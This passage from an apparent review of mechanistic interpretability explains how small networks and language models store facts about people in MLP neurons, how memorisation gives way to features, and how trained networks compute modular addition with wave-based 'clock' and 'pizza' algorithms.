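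Gibson found that the large input weights and the matching output weights were in exactly the same positions, which supports this account. But the account predicts less accurate outputs than the network achieves, and it doesn't explain why the probabilities are so close to equal. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that nearly the same things remain unexplained in their own work. In both networks, the large weights vary in size, the readout departs from the simple theory, and the trained weights outperform the designed ones.

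### How much depends on the loss

Gibson's result shows that trained networks can learn shared codewords without a fourth-power loss. The network minimised the KL divergence, which measures how far its probabilities are from the correct ones. For fixed target probabilities, this is equivalent to minimising cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. The task is still artificial, and missing a token adds far more to the loss than putting a little probability on a wrong one, much as it would under the fourth power.

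Networks can share neurons even under squared error, as the absolute-value networks of Elhage and colleagues did. Those networks had biases and a ReLU on the output, which can remove small false signals, so the rank argument doesn't apply to them. The repaired model needs an unusual loss partly because its output is purely linear, which leaves every false signal in place.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* adds a larger comparison, based on 400 small networks. It measures how many features can be active at once with a linear readout and a cutoff still guaranteed to identify every feature. This limit stayed at about one in networks trained on squared error, but with fourth-power error it rose from about 4.5 to 10.5 as the networks widened, up to 400 neurons. Over the same range, the advantage of the fourth-power networks over an untrained, random arrangement shrank from 42% to 18%. Much of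 the higher exponent's benefit may simply come from stopping training from discarding features, since random directions already reach most of the same limit.

Errors in the output of a language model's MLP layer matter only through their effect on later layers, because no loss scores the layer's features individually. If a later neuron has a threshold that removes leaks of 0.08, a missing feature does far more harm than 99 small leaks, so the shared solution is preferable. If a later layer adds up many outputs without first removing the leaks, the naive solution may be better. The fourth-power loss represents the first case, but single-layer experiments don't show how often that case occurs in a language model.

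## Recognising names and recalling facts

The functions in the previous sections follow simple rules, but much of what a language model learns does not. Nothing in the name "Babe Ruth" implies baseball, so a model has to learn separately that he played it. Since there are always more facts to learn, it helps a model to store them in shared neurons.

### Eight athletes, six neurons

Suppose a network receives a first name and a last name from a list of eight famous athletes and must decide whether they belong to the same person. Eight of the 64 possible pairs are real. One neuron per athlete would solve the task, since ReLU(Babe + Ruth − 1) is 1 only if both names are present, but a hand-built network can do it with six neurons.

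Each neuron covers four athletes. It has weight 1 on their first and last names and a bias of −1, so it outputs 1 if both names in the input belong to its group and 0 otherwise. Each athlete belongs to three groups, and the three neurons form the athlete's codeword. Babe Ruth's is {1, 2, 3}, Peyton Manning's is {1, 3, 5} and Michael Jordan's is {4, 5, 6}. The network adds up the six activations, subtracts 2.5 and answers "famous" if the result is positive:

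| Input | Neurons that output 1 | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peyton Manning | 1, 3, 5 | 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 | famous |
| Peyton Ruth | 1, 3 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 | not famous |
| Babe Jordan | none | 0 − 2.5 = −2.5 | not famous |

For Peyton Ruth, neurons 2 and 5 each receive one of the two names, which the bias cancels.

The code works because the neurons form three pairs, (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6), and each athlete uses one neuron from each pair. Each codeword is therefore a three-digit binary number. Any two athletes differ in at least one digit, so a false pair can activate at most two neurons. Doubling the number of athletes adds one digit, or two neurons, so 64 athletes need only 12 neurons. However, the closest false pair always activates just one neuron fewer than a real pair.

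These neurons work like those in the pairwise-AND construction, but the network only has to detect eight of the 64 pairs, and its single output never has to distinguish one athlete from another.

### Names that cancel

Two neurons can do the same job. Each first name gets a score, and the matching last name gets the opposite score: Babe +1 and Ruth −1, Peyton +2 and Manning −2, Michael +3 and Jordan −3. If s is the sum of the two scores in the input, the neurons compute ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s), and both lower the output for "famous". For Peyton Manning, s is 0 and neither neuron fires. For Peyton Ruth, s is 1 and the first neuron fires. For Babe Jordan, s is −2 and the second fires.

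This works for a list of any length if no name appears in more than one pair. It can fail when pairs share a name. If the list contained Adam Smith, Will Smith and Will Ferrell, then Adam and Will would both need the opposite of Smith's score, and Ferrell would need the same score as Smith, so "Adam Ferrell" would pass as real. The count of two neurons is also a little misleading, because a longer list needs more distinct scores and so more precise weights.

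A six-neuron network trained on the eight athletes used both methods. A couple of neurons raised the scores of groups of athletes, as in the hand-built code, while others formed pairs that lowered the scores of mismatched names. Networks with only two neurons learned only the cancelling method. They learned it reliably if the scores started out negative, but otherwise needed extra help to escape poor solutions.

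The cancelling method loses the athlete's identity because every real name produces zero in both neurons. A later layer cannot distinguish Manning from Jordan, or look up either one's sport, from these outputs. In the six-neuron code, the active neurons still identify the person. Codewords would therefore be more useful in a language model that has to recall facts about people, although in this experiment training produced them only as part of a mixture.

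### Storing examples or storing features

A network can only memorise a list of names, but in many other tasks it can either memorise its training examples or learn features that also apply to new ones. Henighan, Carter and colleagues studied these two outcomes in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023) by limiting the training data of the ReLU-output network that stores five features as a pentagon.

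Their inputs had 10,000 features, each active with probability 0.001, so an example had about ten active features. They rescaled every example to length one and trained networks with two hidden dimensions on T examples, using the whole dataset for each of 50,000 updates. When T was small, the feature directions had no visible pattern, but the hidden vectors of the examples, h = Wx, formed a regular polygon with T corners. The network had stored the examples, rather than the features, in superposition.

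This many examples fit on a circle because they all have the same length and rarely share features. Suppose 30 examples share no features and their directions are spaced 12 degrees apart. When the network receives one example, the readings for the two neighbouring examples are 98% as large as the reading for the example itself. If the readings are 46 and 45, biases equivalent to subtracting 45 leave 1 and 0, and the network reproduces the example exactly. Such a strong bias wouldn't work for a pentagon of features, because feature values vary and the bias would remove the weaker ones.

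With thousands of examples, five feature directions formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the other 9,995. With intermediate numbers of examples, neither features nor examples formed a neat shape, and the error on new data rose before it fell, a pattern called double descent. The error peaked at about 1.01, slightly worse than always outputting zeros, which gives exactly 1. Henighan and colleagues also varied the number of hidden dimensions and found ranges where a larger network did worse on new data.

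Two outside researchers reproduced the main pattern. One of them, Adam Jermyn, found that features took over at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and nobody identified the reason. Jermyn also tested what sets the transition point. Changing p moved it, and networks switched to features once each feature had appeared roughly ten times in the data, though this rule was less exact in networks with more dimensions. Changing the weight decay did not move the transition, although weight decay pushes weights toward zero and so might have kept the network from fitting ever more examples onto the circle.

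A network can also store features and individual examples at once. When one example appeared five times in a dataset of 30,000, it took the place of one of the five features in the pentagon.

### Athletes in a language model

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain fact lookup neuron by neuron in a real language model, Pythia 2.8B. They used prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players whose sport the model predicted with a probability above one half.

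Their initial experiments narrowed down where the lookup happens. Counting layers from zero, attention in layers 0 and 1 brings the first name's embedding to the position of the last name. MLP layers 2 to 6 then turn the combined names into a representation from which a linear readout can recover the sport. Later attention heads, most importantly one in layer 16, carry the sport to the end of the prompt. The researchers removed attention after layer 1 and replaced everything after layer 6 with a linear readout built from the weights of the layer 16 head. This simplified model still identified the sport about 85% of the time, so they had five MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons in total, left to explain.

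The simplest hypothesis was that these neurons work much like those in the six-neuron network. Each neuron would detect the names of several athletes and write out what the model knows about them, independently of the other neurons. Its predictions failed:

- The five layers should not depend on each other. Yet cutting the connections between them, especially those from layer 2, clearly hurt performance.
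- The same neurons should supply every fact about an athlete. For nine facts about Michael Jordan, the neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly unrelated to those that mattered for another.
- The neurons that directly affect the answer should compute the AND of the two names themselves. The researchers measured how much more strongly a neuron responds to both names together than its responses to each name separately would predict. For the median neuron, only about 23% of this excess came from its own activation function. The rest was already in its input.

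The dependence between layers suggested an alternative, in which the early layers might scramble each full name into its own direction, called a hash, nearly perpendicular to those of other names. Later layers could then look up the sport without confusing athletes who share a name. Without this scrambling, if a neuron's input is just the sum of the two names' contributions and it fires above a threshold for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, it must also fire for at least one of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, because the false names contain the same four parts. The cancelling network avoids this problem because its neurons do not fire for real names.

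A pure version of this hypothesis is also false. Hashing alone would not make an athlete's sport readable, so a linear readout should do no better than chance until the lookup begins. But the readout's accuracy rose fairly smoothly through the layers, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. Real athletes' names also produced larger MLP outputs than made-up combinations, though a hash should treat the two alike. However, the layers did much of the scrambling that the hypothesis requires. On a scale where 0% means that a layer's output is a simple sum of contributions from the two names and 100% means that no such structure remains, most layers reached 60% to 70%. Nanda and colleagues concluded that partial hashing remained plausible but was very hard to test.

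One neuron in layer 5 did have a clear role. It responded more strongly to baseball players than to other athletes, and ablating it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Part of its effect was to amplify information produced by earlier layers. In ordinary text it also responded to unrelated things, such as the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External links" heading.

### Why they stopped

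Nanda and colleagues trained networks with one or two MLP layers to assign random binary labels to pairs of integers, so that they could study memorisation without the complications of a language model. They knew all the data and could generate as much as they wanted, but these networks were no easier to interpret. After six or seven person-months of work on the whole project, they gave up on a neuron-level account.

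The researchers argue that this failure should not be surprising. When a network learns a general rule, its intermediate steps may correspond to features that help with many inputs, such as edges in an image. Pure memorisation has no such features, because knowing one athlete's sport barely helps to predict another's. A neuron that outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge is a small lookup table, and the layer's output is a sum of these tables. Each neuron may have no further meaning. The researchers therefore suggest treating the early MLP layers as a black box that produces an embedding for a whole name, and studying how later layers use it.

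The six-neuron network shows a limit of this argument. It memorises an arbitrary list, and its neurons represent arbitrary groups of four athletes, yet the binary code explains exactly how it works. So an explanation can describe how a lookup table is organised even if its entries follow no pattern. Nanda and colleagues allow for this possibility, but say they know of no efficient way to search for such schemes.

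Their case study may also have been too small to reveal one. Recording the sports of 1,500 athletes takes about 2,400 bits, while the five layers have 50,000 neurons. The researchers acknowledge that this leaves the problem underdetermined. These facts alone would not force the model to share neurons, so any pressure to do so must come from the other things it stores.

### Neurons tied to one person

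Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) later reported a more encouraging result in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They looked for single neurons that give a model access to all the facts it has stored about a person, place or organisation. For each of 200 well-known names, they ranked all the MLP neurons in a model by how strongly and consistently each responded to the name across different prompts. In the language model Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in one of the first six layers for 99% of the names.

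They then multiplied each top neuron's activation by a negative number. For Barack Obama's neuron, a factor of −3 reduced a normalised measure of recall from 1 to 0.12 while leaving recall about Donald Trump almost unchanged. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a similarly specific effect. In the opposite test, the researchers replaced a name with "X", gave the model an average of many names' representations at that position, and activated one neuron. For questions the model could answer when given the name, the correct answer was in its top five predictions 63% of the time, compared with 2% when the wrong neuron was activated. The same neuron usually responded to misspellings of a name and to its forms in other languages.

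These interventions are stronger than ordinary ablation. A negative factor pushes the activation past zero, and the researchers chose the strength of the activated neuron separately for each name. The effects were weaker in the other six models, and the names were all popular ones. Perhaps very famous people have largely dedicated neurons while less famous people share them, but Yona and colleagues did not test this. Their result is compatible with the failure in Pythia, since finding the neuron that gives access to a person does not explain how later neurons retrieve the person's sport.

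### How many facts fit in a layer

As with lists of ANDs, counting bits gives a limit that does not depend on how the network works. Storing F facts, each with F possible answers, takes about F log₂ F bits, so at a fixed number of bits per parameter, the number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to F log F.

*Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* studies small networks trained to memorise a square table of random bits. The input is the sum of two embeddings, one for the row and one for the column. Each hidden neuron can produce a simple pattern, such as a 1 wherever one of its rows meets one of its columns, and the readout adds and subtracts these patterns to build the table. The trained networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, while the best hand-built solution reached 1.58, so part of the trained networks' method remains unexplained.

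At the limit of 2 bits per parameter, storing a million facts, each with a million possible answers, would take about 10 million parameters. In a model with 1,000 dimensions, each neuron has about 2,000 weights, so this would take about 5,000 neurons, or 200 facts per neuron. A layer that gives each fact its own neuron would need a million neurons, 200 times as many.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, showed how to come closer. They represent each question by a random vector e and each answer by a random vector u. A layer has stored a fact if its output for the question matches the correct answer's vector better than any other answer's. Even a single matrix can store many facts, as the sum of their products u eᵀ. In 1,000 dimensions, two random vectors typically overlap by about 0.03, so each unrelated fact adds an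 error of about 0.001 to a wrong answer's score. With 10,000 facts, these errors mostly cancel and total about 0.1, compared with a score of 1 for the correct answer. If the vectors had to be perpendicular, only 1,000 facts would fit.

An MLP layer can make the errors smaller. With random input weights and suitable output weights, its neurons together approximate a power of each overlap. Squaring, for example, turns an overlap of 0.03 into about 0.001. Nichani and colleagues proved that m neurons with d-dimensional inputs can store a number of facts proportional to md, up to logarithmic factors. When they trained MLPs on the same task, md had to grow in proportion to F log F to store F facts, as the bit count requires.

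The logarithmic factors in their proof are large, and later work has mostly reduced them. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, first map each question to a short compressed code, then expand the code into the answer with a linear map. Their networks need 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the 2024 construction and scale like trained ones. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, use neurons that multiply two weighted sums of the input, a simplified form of SwiGLU. The layer then approximately squares the overlap between the current question and each stored one, and the interference is of order

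√(F log F / (md))

The interference therefore stays small as long as md grows in proportion to F log F, which matches the limit from counting bits. The most efficient version, which fits the weights by least squares instead of choosing them randomly, needs 10 to 104 times fewer parameters than the 2024 construction. Networks trained by gradient descent need 6 to 10 times fewer parameters than the least-squares version.

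For a transformer to retrieve a fact stored in an MLP, the correct answer must beat the alternatives by a clear margin, because attention gives the MLP a slightly noisy version of the question. When Garcia and colleagues inserted trained fact-storing MLPs into a small transformer, its accuracy lagged until the smallest margin was well above zero. In this setting, the MLP they constructed needed at most three times as many parameters as a trained one. They could also change a tenth of the facts in a one-layer transformer almost perfectly by replacing its whole MLP with one trained on the revised list.

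These constructions show that an MLP layer can store facts about as efficiently as trained networks do. But any method that uses its parameters efficiently must scale this way, so the match is weak evidence that trained networks use the same method. The constructions also don't show whether gradient descent can reach this capacity in a full transformer. In experiments from *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026), a trained one-layer transformer reached it when its input sequences were short.

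### When the facts are not in the MLP

All these capacity results assume fixed embeddings. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) show in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* that the MLP can have a very different role when the embeddings are trained too. Their one-layer transformer had to learn random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 kinds of fact per subject, such as a person's birthplace or occupation.

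With trainable embeddings, each subject's vector became a sum of parts, one for each of its facts, and the MLP selected the part needed to answer the question. For eight kinds of fact and an MLP of 64 neurons, the number of dimensions needed grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects. With frozen embeddings, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of subjects. The limit on bits still applies with trainable embeddings, because every subject adds another vector to the embedding table, where the facts are stored instead of in the MLP.

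To confirm the MLP's role, Ravfogel and colleagues froze a trained network, invented new facts and calculated subject embeddings that encoded them. The unchanged MLP answered many questions about the new facts correctly. When a network had too few dimensions, 78% to 84% of its wrong answers were correct for another question about the same subject, such as the person's occupation instead of their birthplace. Networks with frozen embeddings made this mistake much less often.

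A language model cannot store everything about Michael Jordan in one token's embedding, because his name takes two tokens and both also appear in other people's names. Its early layers must first combine the two tokens into one representation, as Nanda and colleagues proposed. In five language models, Ravfogel and colleagues found that linear readouts could recover facts from the last token of a name, and worked best between about 50% and 80% of the way through the layers. This is consistent with their account, but they tested the MLP's selecting role by intervention only in the toy model.

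## Modular addition, worked out neuron by neuron

Modular addition follows a rule, unlike facts about athletes, which a network can only memorise. A network that learns the rule can answer questions outside its training data. The network receives two whole numbers a and b, each between 0 and P − 1, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by P. On a 12-hour clock, where P is 12, 10 + 5 gives 3.

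Networks trained on part of the addition table often memorise that part first and learn the rule much later. Accuracy on the training pairs soon reaches 100%, while accuracy on the other pairs stays low for thousands of passes through the data and then rises steeply. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

### Adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons had learned when trained to add modulo P = 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs, and its test accuracy jumped after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

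The network represented each number as an angle. At frequency f, the number a has the angle ωa, where ω = 2πf/P, so counting from 0 to P goes around a circle f times. The embedding contained the cosine and sine of this angle, and the attention and MLP layers combined the two numbers according to the identities

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb
sin(ω(a + b)) = sin ωa cos ωb + cos ωa sin ωb

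The output weights then gave each possible answer c the score

cos(ω(a + b)) cos ωc + sin(ω(a + b)) sin ωc = cos(ω(a + b − c))

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

A single frequency barely separates the correct answer from the wrong ones, because the correct answer scores 1 and some wrong answer always scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and no other answer scores more than about 2.6.

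Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation with ablations. The five frequencies correspond to ten directions in the space of neuron activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, and removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained over 85% of the variation in activation. Replacing the activations of all 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

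These tests show what the MLP layer computes, but they don't explain how ReLU neurons, which cannot multiply, produce products of cosines.

### What happens before the jump

Once they knew the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it earlier in training, using two progress measures. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output. The excluded loss is the loss on the training data when those frequencies are removed, so it measures how well the network does by memorisation alone.

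For the first 1,400 passes, the excluded loss fell along with the training loss, so the network was memorising. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, although the ordinary training and test losses hardly changed. The network was therefore already replacing memorised answers with the general algorithm. Test performance improved suddenly only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when the network lost the rest of the memorised solution.

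Computing the measures requires knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, so they cannot predict when a new network will make the jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that progress measures are typically retrospective in this way.

Nanda and colleagues attribute the switch to weight decay, which favours the general algorithm over memorisation because the algorithm needs smaller weights. Their networks never generalised without some form of regularisation. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this kind of account also correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network learns the rule and later loses it.

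However, weight decay is not always necessary. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) reports the same delayed jump in a simpler network trained by plain gradient descent with no explicit regularisation, and the weights started to grow when the jump began. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang et al., 2026), the network was trained with strong weight decay, yet its weights also kept growing during the sharpest fall in test loss. Shrinking weights are therefore not a reliable sign that a network is about to generalise.

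### A solution with squared neurons

Gromov's network is simple enough to solve by hand. It has no attention or biases, and each neuron squares its input instead of applying ReLU. A neuron has one frequency f and two phases, φ₁ and φ₂, which shift its waves along the number line. Its activation is

[cos(ωa + φ₁) + cos(ωb + φ₂)]²

Expanding the square gives five terms:

1 + ½ cos(2ωa + 2φ₁) + ½ cos(2ωb + 2φ₂) + cos(ω(a − b) + φ₁ − φ₂) + cos(ω(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂)

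Only the last term depends on a + b alone. To pick it out, the neuron's output weight for answer c is cos(ωc + φ₁ + φ₂). The product of two cosines is half the cosine of their difference plus half the cosine of their sum, so the last term contributes

½ cos(ω(a + b − c)) + ½ cos(ω(a + b + c) + 2φ₁ + 2φ₂)

The phases cancel in the term ½ cos(ω(a + b − c)), but all other terms in the neuron's output still contain a phase. For example, the term with 2ωa produces two waves with phases φ₁ − φ₂ and 3φ₁ + φ₂. Across many neurons with the same frequency but different random phases, these other terms average close to zero, leaving ½ cos(ω(a + b − c)). Adding the averages for all frequencies from 1 to (P − 1)/2, for odd P, gives (P − 1)/4 for the correct answer and −1/4 for every other answer.

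The case P = 5 is small enough to check. Let a = 3 and b = 4, so the correct answer is 2. There are two frequencies, and six neurons for each are enough to cancel the unwanted waves exactly if φ₁ runs from 0° to 300° in steps of 60° and φ₂ = 4φ₁. At frequency 1, 3 and 4 have angles 216° and 288°. The neuron with φ₁ = 120° has φ₂ = 480°, which is the same as 120°. Its input is cos 336° + cos 48° = 1.58, so its activation is 2.50. Its output weight for answer 2 is cos 24° = 0.91, so it adds 2.29 to that answer's score.

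The six neurons at frequency 1 add −0.20, 0.08, 2.29, 1.01, −0.12 and −0.05 to the correct answer's score, which makes 3 apart from rounding. Frequency 2 adds another 3, so the correct answer scores 6, while the other four answers score −1.5 each. Individual neurons can favor a wrong answer. For example, the one with both phases at 0° gives its highest score to answer 0.

Many networks add the embeddings of a and b before the neurons receive them, which forces φ₁ and φ₂ to be equal. The waves with phase φ₁ − φ₂ then have no phase left and cannot cancel. He and colleagues show that this creates false peaks at 2a and 2b, which rise half as far above the other scores as the correct peak does. In the example, 2a and 2b leave remainders of 1 and 3:

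| Network for P = 5, a = 3, b = 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 (correct) | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate phases, 12 neurons | −1.5 | −1.5 | 6 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Equal phases (0°, 120°, 240°), 6 neurons | −1.5 | 0.375 | 2.25 | 0.375 | −1.5 |

### Do trained networks use this solution?

Gromov trained networks with P = 97 and found approximately periodic weights. The output phase was usually close to φ₁ + φ₂, as the derivation requires. Trained networks also reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than the formula required with random phases, presumably because training can adjust the phases to cancel better.

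Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) object in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that finding a single frequency in each neuron's weights does not show that the network uses the formula. The match between the phases is more evidence, but an intervention would be more convincing.

He et al. trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 23, then replaced the ReLU with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x² or x⁴, but fell to about 4% with x or x³, which is chance level for 23 possible answers. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the x/2 part cancels across neurons with different phases. The output therefore depends on the |x|/2 part, which is the same for x and −x. Since x² also has this symmetry, a network that uses x² is a good guide to the ReLU one.

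Gromov found by experiment that the derived weights also work with ReLU, given more neurons, but had no proof. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that when P is an odd prime, a network with cosine weights and random phases has a probability of answering correctly that approaches 1 as the number of ReLU neurons grows.

### The clock and the pizza

Two networks can solve the task perfectly and still appear to use different algorithms. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which adds the embeddings of the two numbers and leaves all the nonlinear computation to the MLP layer.

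Nanda and colleagues described the clock algorithm, in which the network adds two angles. This requires multiplication, which attention can provide because it multiplies information about one number by a weight that can depend on the other.

The pizza algorithm starts with the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle:

cos(ω(a − b)/2) × (cos(ω(a + b)/2), sin(ω(a + b)/2))

Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to find out which line the midpoint is on. The first factor can be negative, which puts the midpoint on the opposite side of the centre. Absolute values remove this ambiguity, and ReLU neurons can compute them easily. The network can then use the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t to turn half the angle into the whole angle. The two algorithms give answer c different scores:

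clock: cos(ω(a + b − c))
pizza: |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| × cos(ω(a + b − c))

The pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. With an odd P, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite ones still get weak scores. Several frequencies help because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the constant-attention network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 33%.

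On these isolated circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The researchers then varied the strength of attention between the two extremes and found a sharp switch from pizza to clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch.

These two algorithms do not account for all the trained networks. Of the one-layer transformers that solved the task, only 34% had embeddings that met Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion for circles. With two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left unexplained.

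### Neurons as strips under a curve

Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP layer on every pair of inputs and confirmed that it doubles the angle, but this did not explain how its neurons do so. Yip and colleagues explained the neurons' method in terms of numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up the areas of thin strips.

In a constant-attention network, a neuron with frequency f and phase φ receives an input proportional to

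cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ) = 2 cos(ω(a − b)/2) × cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)

The factor containing a − b is the same for every neuron at that frequency, so we can set it aside. The neuron's output weight for answer c is roughly cos(ωc + 2φ), because the output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase. Apart from its scale, the neuron therefore adds

ReLU(cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(ωc + 2φ)

to the score for c. For a fixed question and answer, this expression traces a curve as φ varies. Each neuron supplies the height of the curve at its own phase, and the size of its weights sets the width of its strip. The sum over neurons approximates the area under the curve over a full turn:

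∫ ReLU(cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(ω(a + b − c))

To check this, let t = ω(a + b)/2 + φ. The ReLU is zero unless t is between −90° and 90°, and the area under cos t × cos 2t over that range is 2/3. The rest of the expression gives the required score, cos(ω(a + b − c)).

The integral describes the layer with one formula for all inputs and a phase and strip width for each neuron, which is shorter than listing what 512 neurons do on 3,481 input pairs. Yip and colleagues also used it to bound the layer's error without running the network on every pair. They split ReLU into x/2 and |x|/2 and handled the linear half separately. For the other half, the slope of the curve is never more than 2, so the curve stays close to the strip's height within a narrow strip. Adding up the largest possible error for each strip takes time proportional to the number of neurons.

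In the main network, which used four frequencies, the error bound was between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, while the actual error was only 3% to 5%. The explanation is much more accurate than the bound guarantees, partly because the bound ignores that errors in neighbouring strips partly cancel.

The pattern did not hold in every network. In 100 of 151 networks trained from different random starts, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. The phases were roughly evenly spread in only 54 of these 100. Even so, the integration errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies in the 100 networks.

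Most neurons also had a smaller wave at twice their main frequency. It looks like an impurity, but it compensates for the weakness of the pizza algorithm. Its contribution is proportional to

−cos(ω(a − b)) × cos(ω(a + b − c))

When a and b are opposite on the main circle, cos(ω(a − b)) is −1, so this wave supports the correct answer where the main score is zero. As a result, the clock formula fits the full scores of the constant-attention network better than the pizza formula does, explaining 98% of the variation compared with 86%. The pizza formula fits better for the scores produced by the absolute-value half of ReLU alone, explaining 99% of the variation compared with 85%. Zhong and colleagues had also noticed the extra circles, but thought these circles contributed little to the final predictions.

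### One family of algorithms

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are versions of the same algorithm. They studied MLPs and transformers with one to four layers and found that most neurons in the first MLP layer respond to a sum of two waves, one in a and one in b.

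Such a neuron can look as if it responds to unrelated numbers. For P = 113 and frequency 14, adding 8 to a number moves it to an adjacent position on the circle, because 14 × 8 = 112, one less than P. A neuron that responds strongly to 0 therefore responds almost as strongly to 8, 16 and 105. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle, and combining several frequencies leaves only one candidate.

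McCracken and colleagues compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A prime P has no exact groups of this kind, so they call the network's version approximate.

They also prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of P. By their formula, four random frequencies are enough for P = 113 to give at least a 50% chance that the correct answer's score exceeds every other score by more than 10% of the correct answer's score. This is consistent with the small number of frequencies that transformers use.

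In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) conclude, partly from the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, that the clock circuit does not occur naturally. They examined the inputs to the ReLU for all the neurons at one frequency. In both the "clock" and the "pizza" network, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variation in these inputs, and the inputs filled a disc, as the midpoints in the pizza algorithm do. Networks that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of added together have separate phases for a and b, and their neuron inputs form a torus in four dimensions.

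This conflicts with the earlier results less than it seems to. Nanda and colleagues described neurons' activations using products of sines and cosines, but a neuron can create such products from a simple sum, as the squared neuron does. Zhong and colleagues distinguished their algorithms mainly by how the output scores depend on a − b, and networks with the same first step can still differ in that dependence. The two networks probably share the first step and differ in how well they correct for opposite numbers. The broader claim about remainders is harder to test because such a general description fits networks with very different weights.

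### Why training finds waves

Weights without this neat wave structure can also solve the task. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) uses the margin to explain why training tends to produce waves. The margin is the smallest gap on any input between the correct answer's score and the best wrong one. An earlier theorem shows that the weights that minimise the usual classification loss plus a very weak penalty on their size have nearly the largest margin possible for weights of that size.

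Morwani and colleagues proved that with at least 4(P − 1) neurons with squared activations, every network with the largest margin has the form Gromov derived. Each neuron has one frequency, its output phase is φ₁ + φ₂, and every frequency from 1 to (P − 1)/2 appears in the network.

Each neuron uses a single frequency because splitting its weights between frequencies would reduce the amount it can contribute to the margin. A neuron's average contribution is a sum over frequencies. For each frequency, the contribution is at most proportional to the product of three amplitudes: the strength of that frequency in the neuron's weights for a, for b and for the output. The penalty limits the sum of the squared amplitudes. If a neuron divides this total equally between two frequencies, each amplitude shrinks by a factor of √2, and each product falls to 35% of the single-frequency value. The two products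 together give only 71% of that value.

The theorem assumes that the network trains on the whole addition table, so it does not explain why a network generalises to pairs it has not seen. It also uses an unusual weight penalty. In a ReLU network with an ordinary penalty, about 90% of the power in a typical neuron's input weights was at one frequency, rather than nearly all. The theorem also predicts that every frequency will appear, but the transformer studied by Nanda and colleagues used only five. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer makes networks use a few frequencies instead of all of them.

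A theorem about the best solution also does not explain how training reaches it. He et al. studied this for squared neurons with small random starting weights. Each neuron starts with a mixture of all frequencies, which at first grow independently. A frequency grows faster the stronger it is and the closer its output phase is to twice its input phase. Small initial advantages therefore increase until one frequency dominates, much as the largest starting weight came to dominate in the model of accidental mixing. Neurons with different starting weights end up with different frequencies and phases, and the network needs this variety for the unwanted waves to cancel.

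*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) analyses a related network in which the vectors encoding the numbers contain some frequencies more strongly than others. The network learns the frequencies one after another, starting with the strongest. The paper notes that similar waves appear in large language models that do arithmetic.

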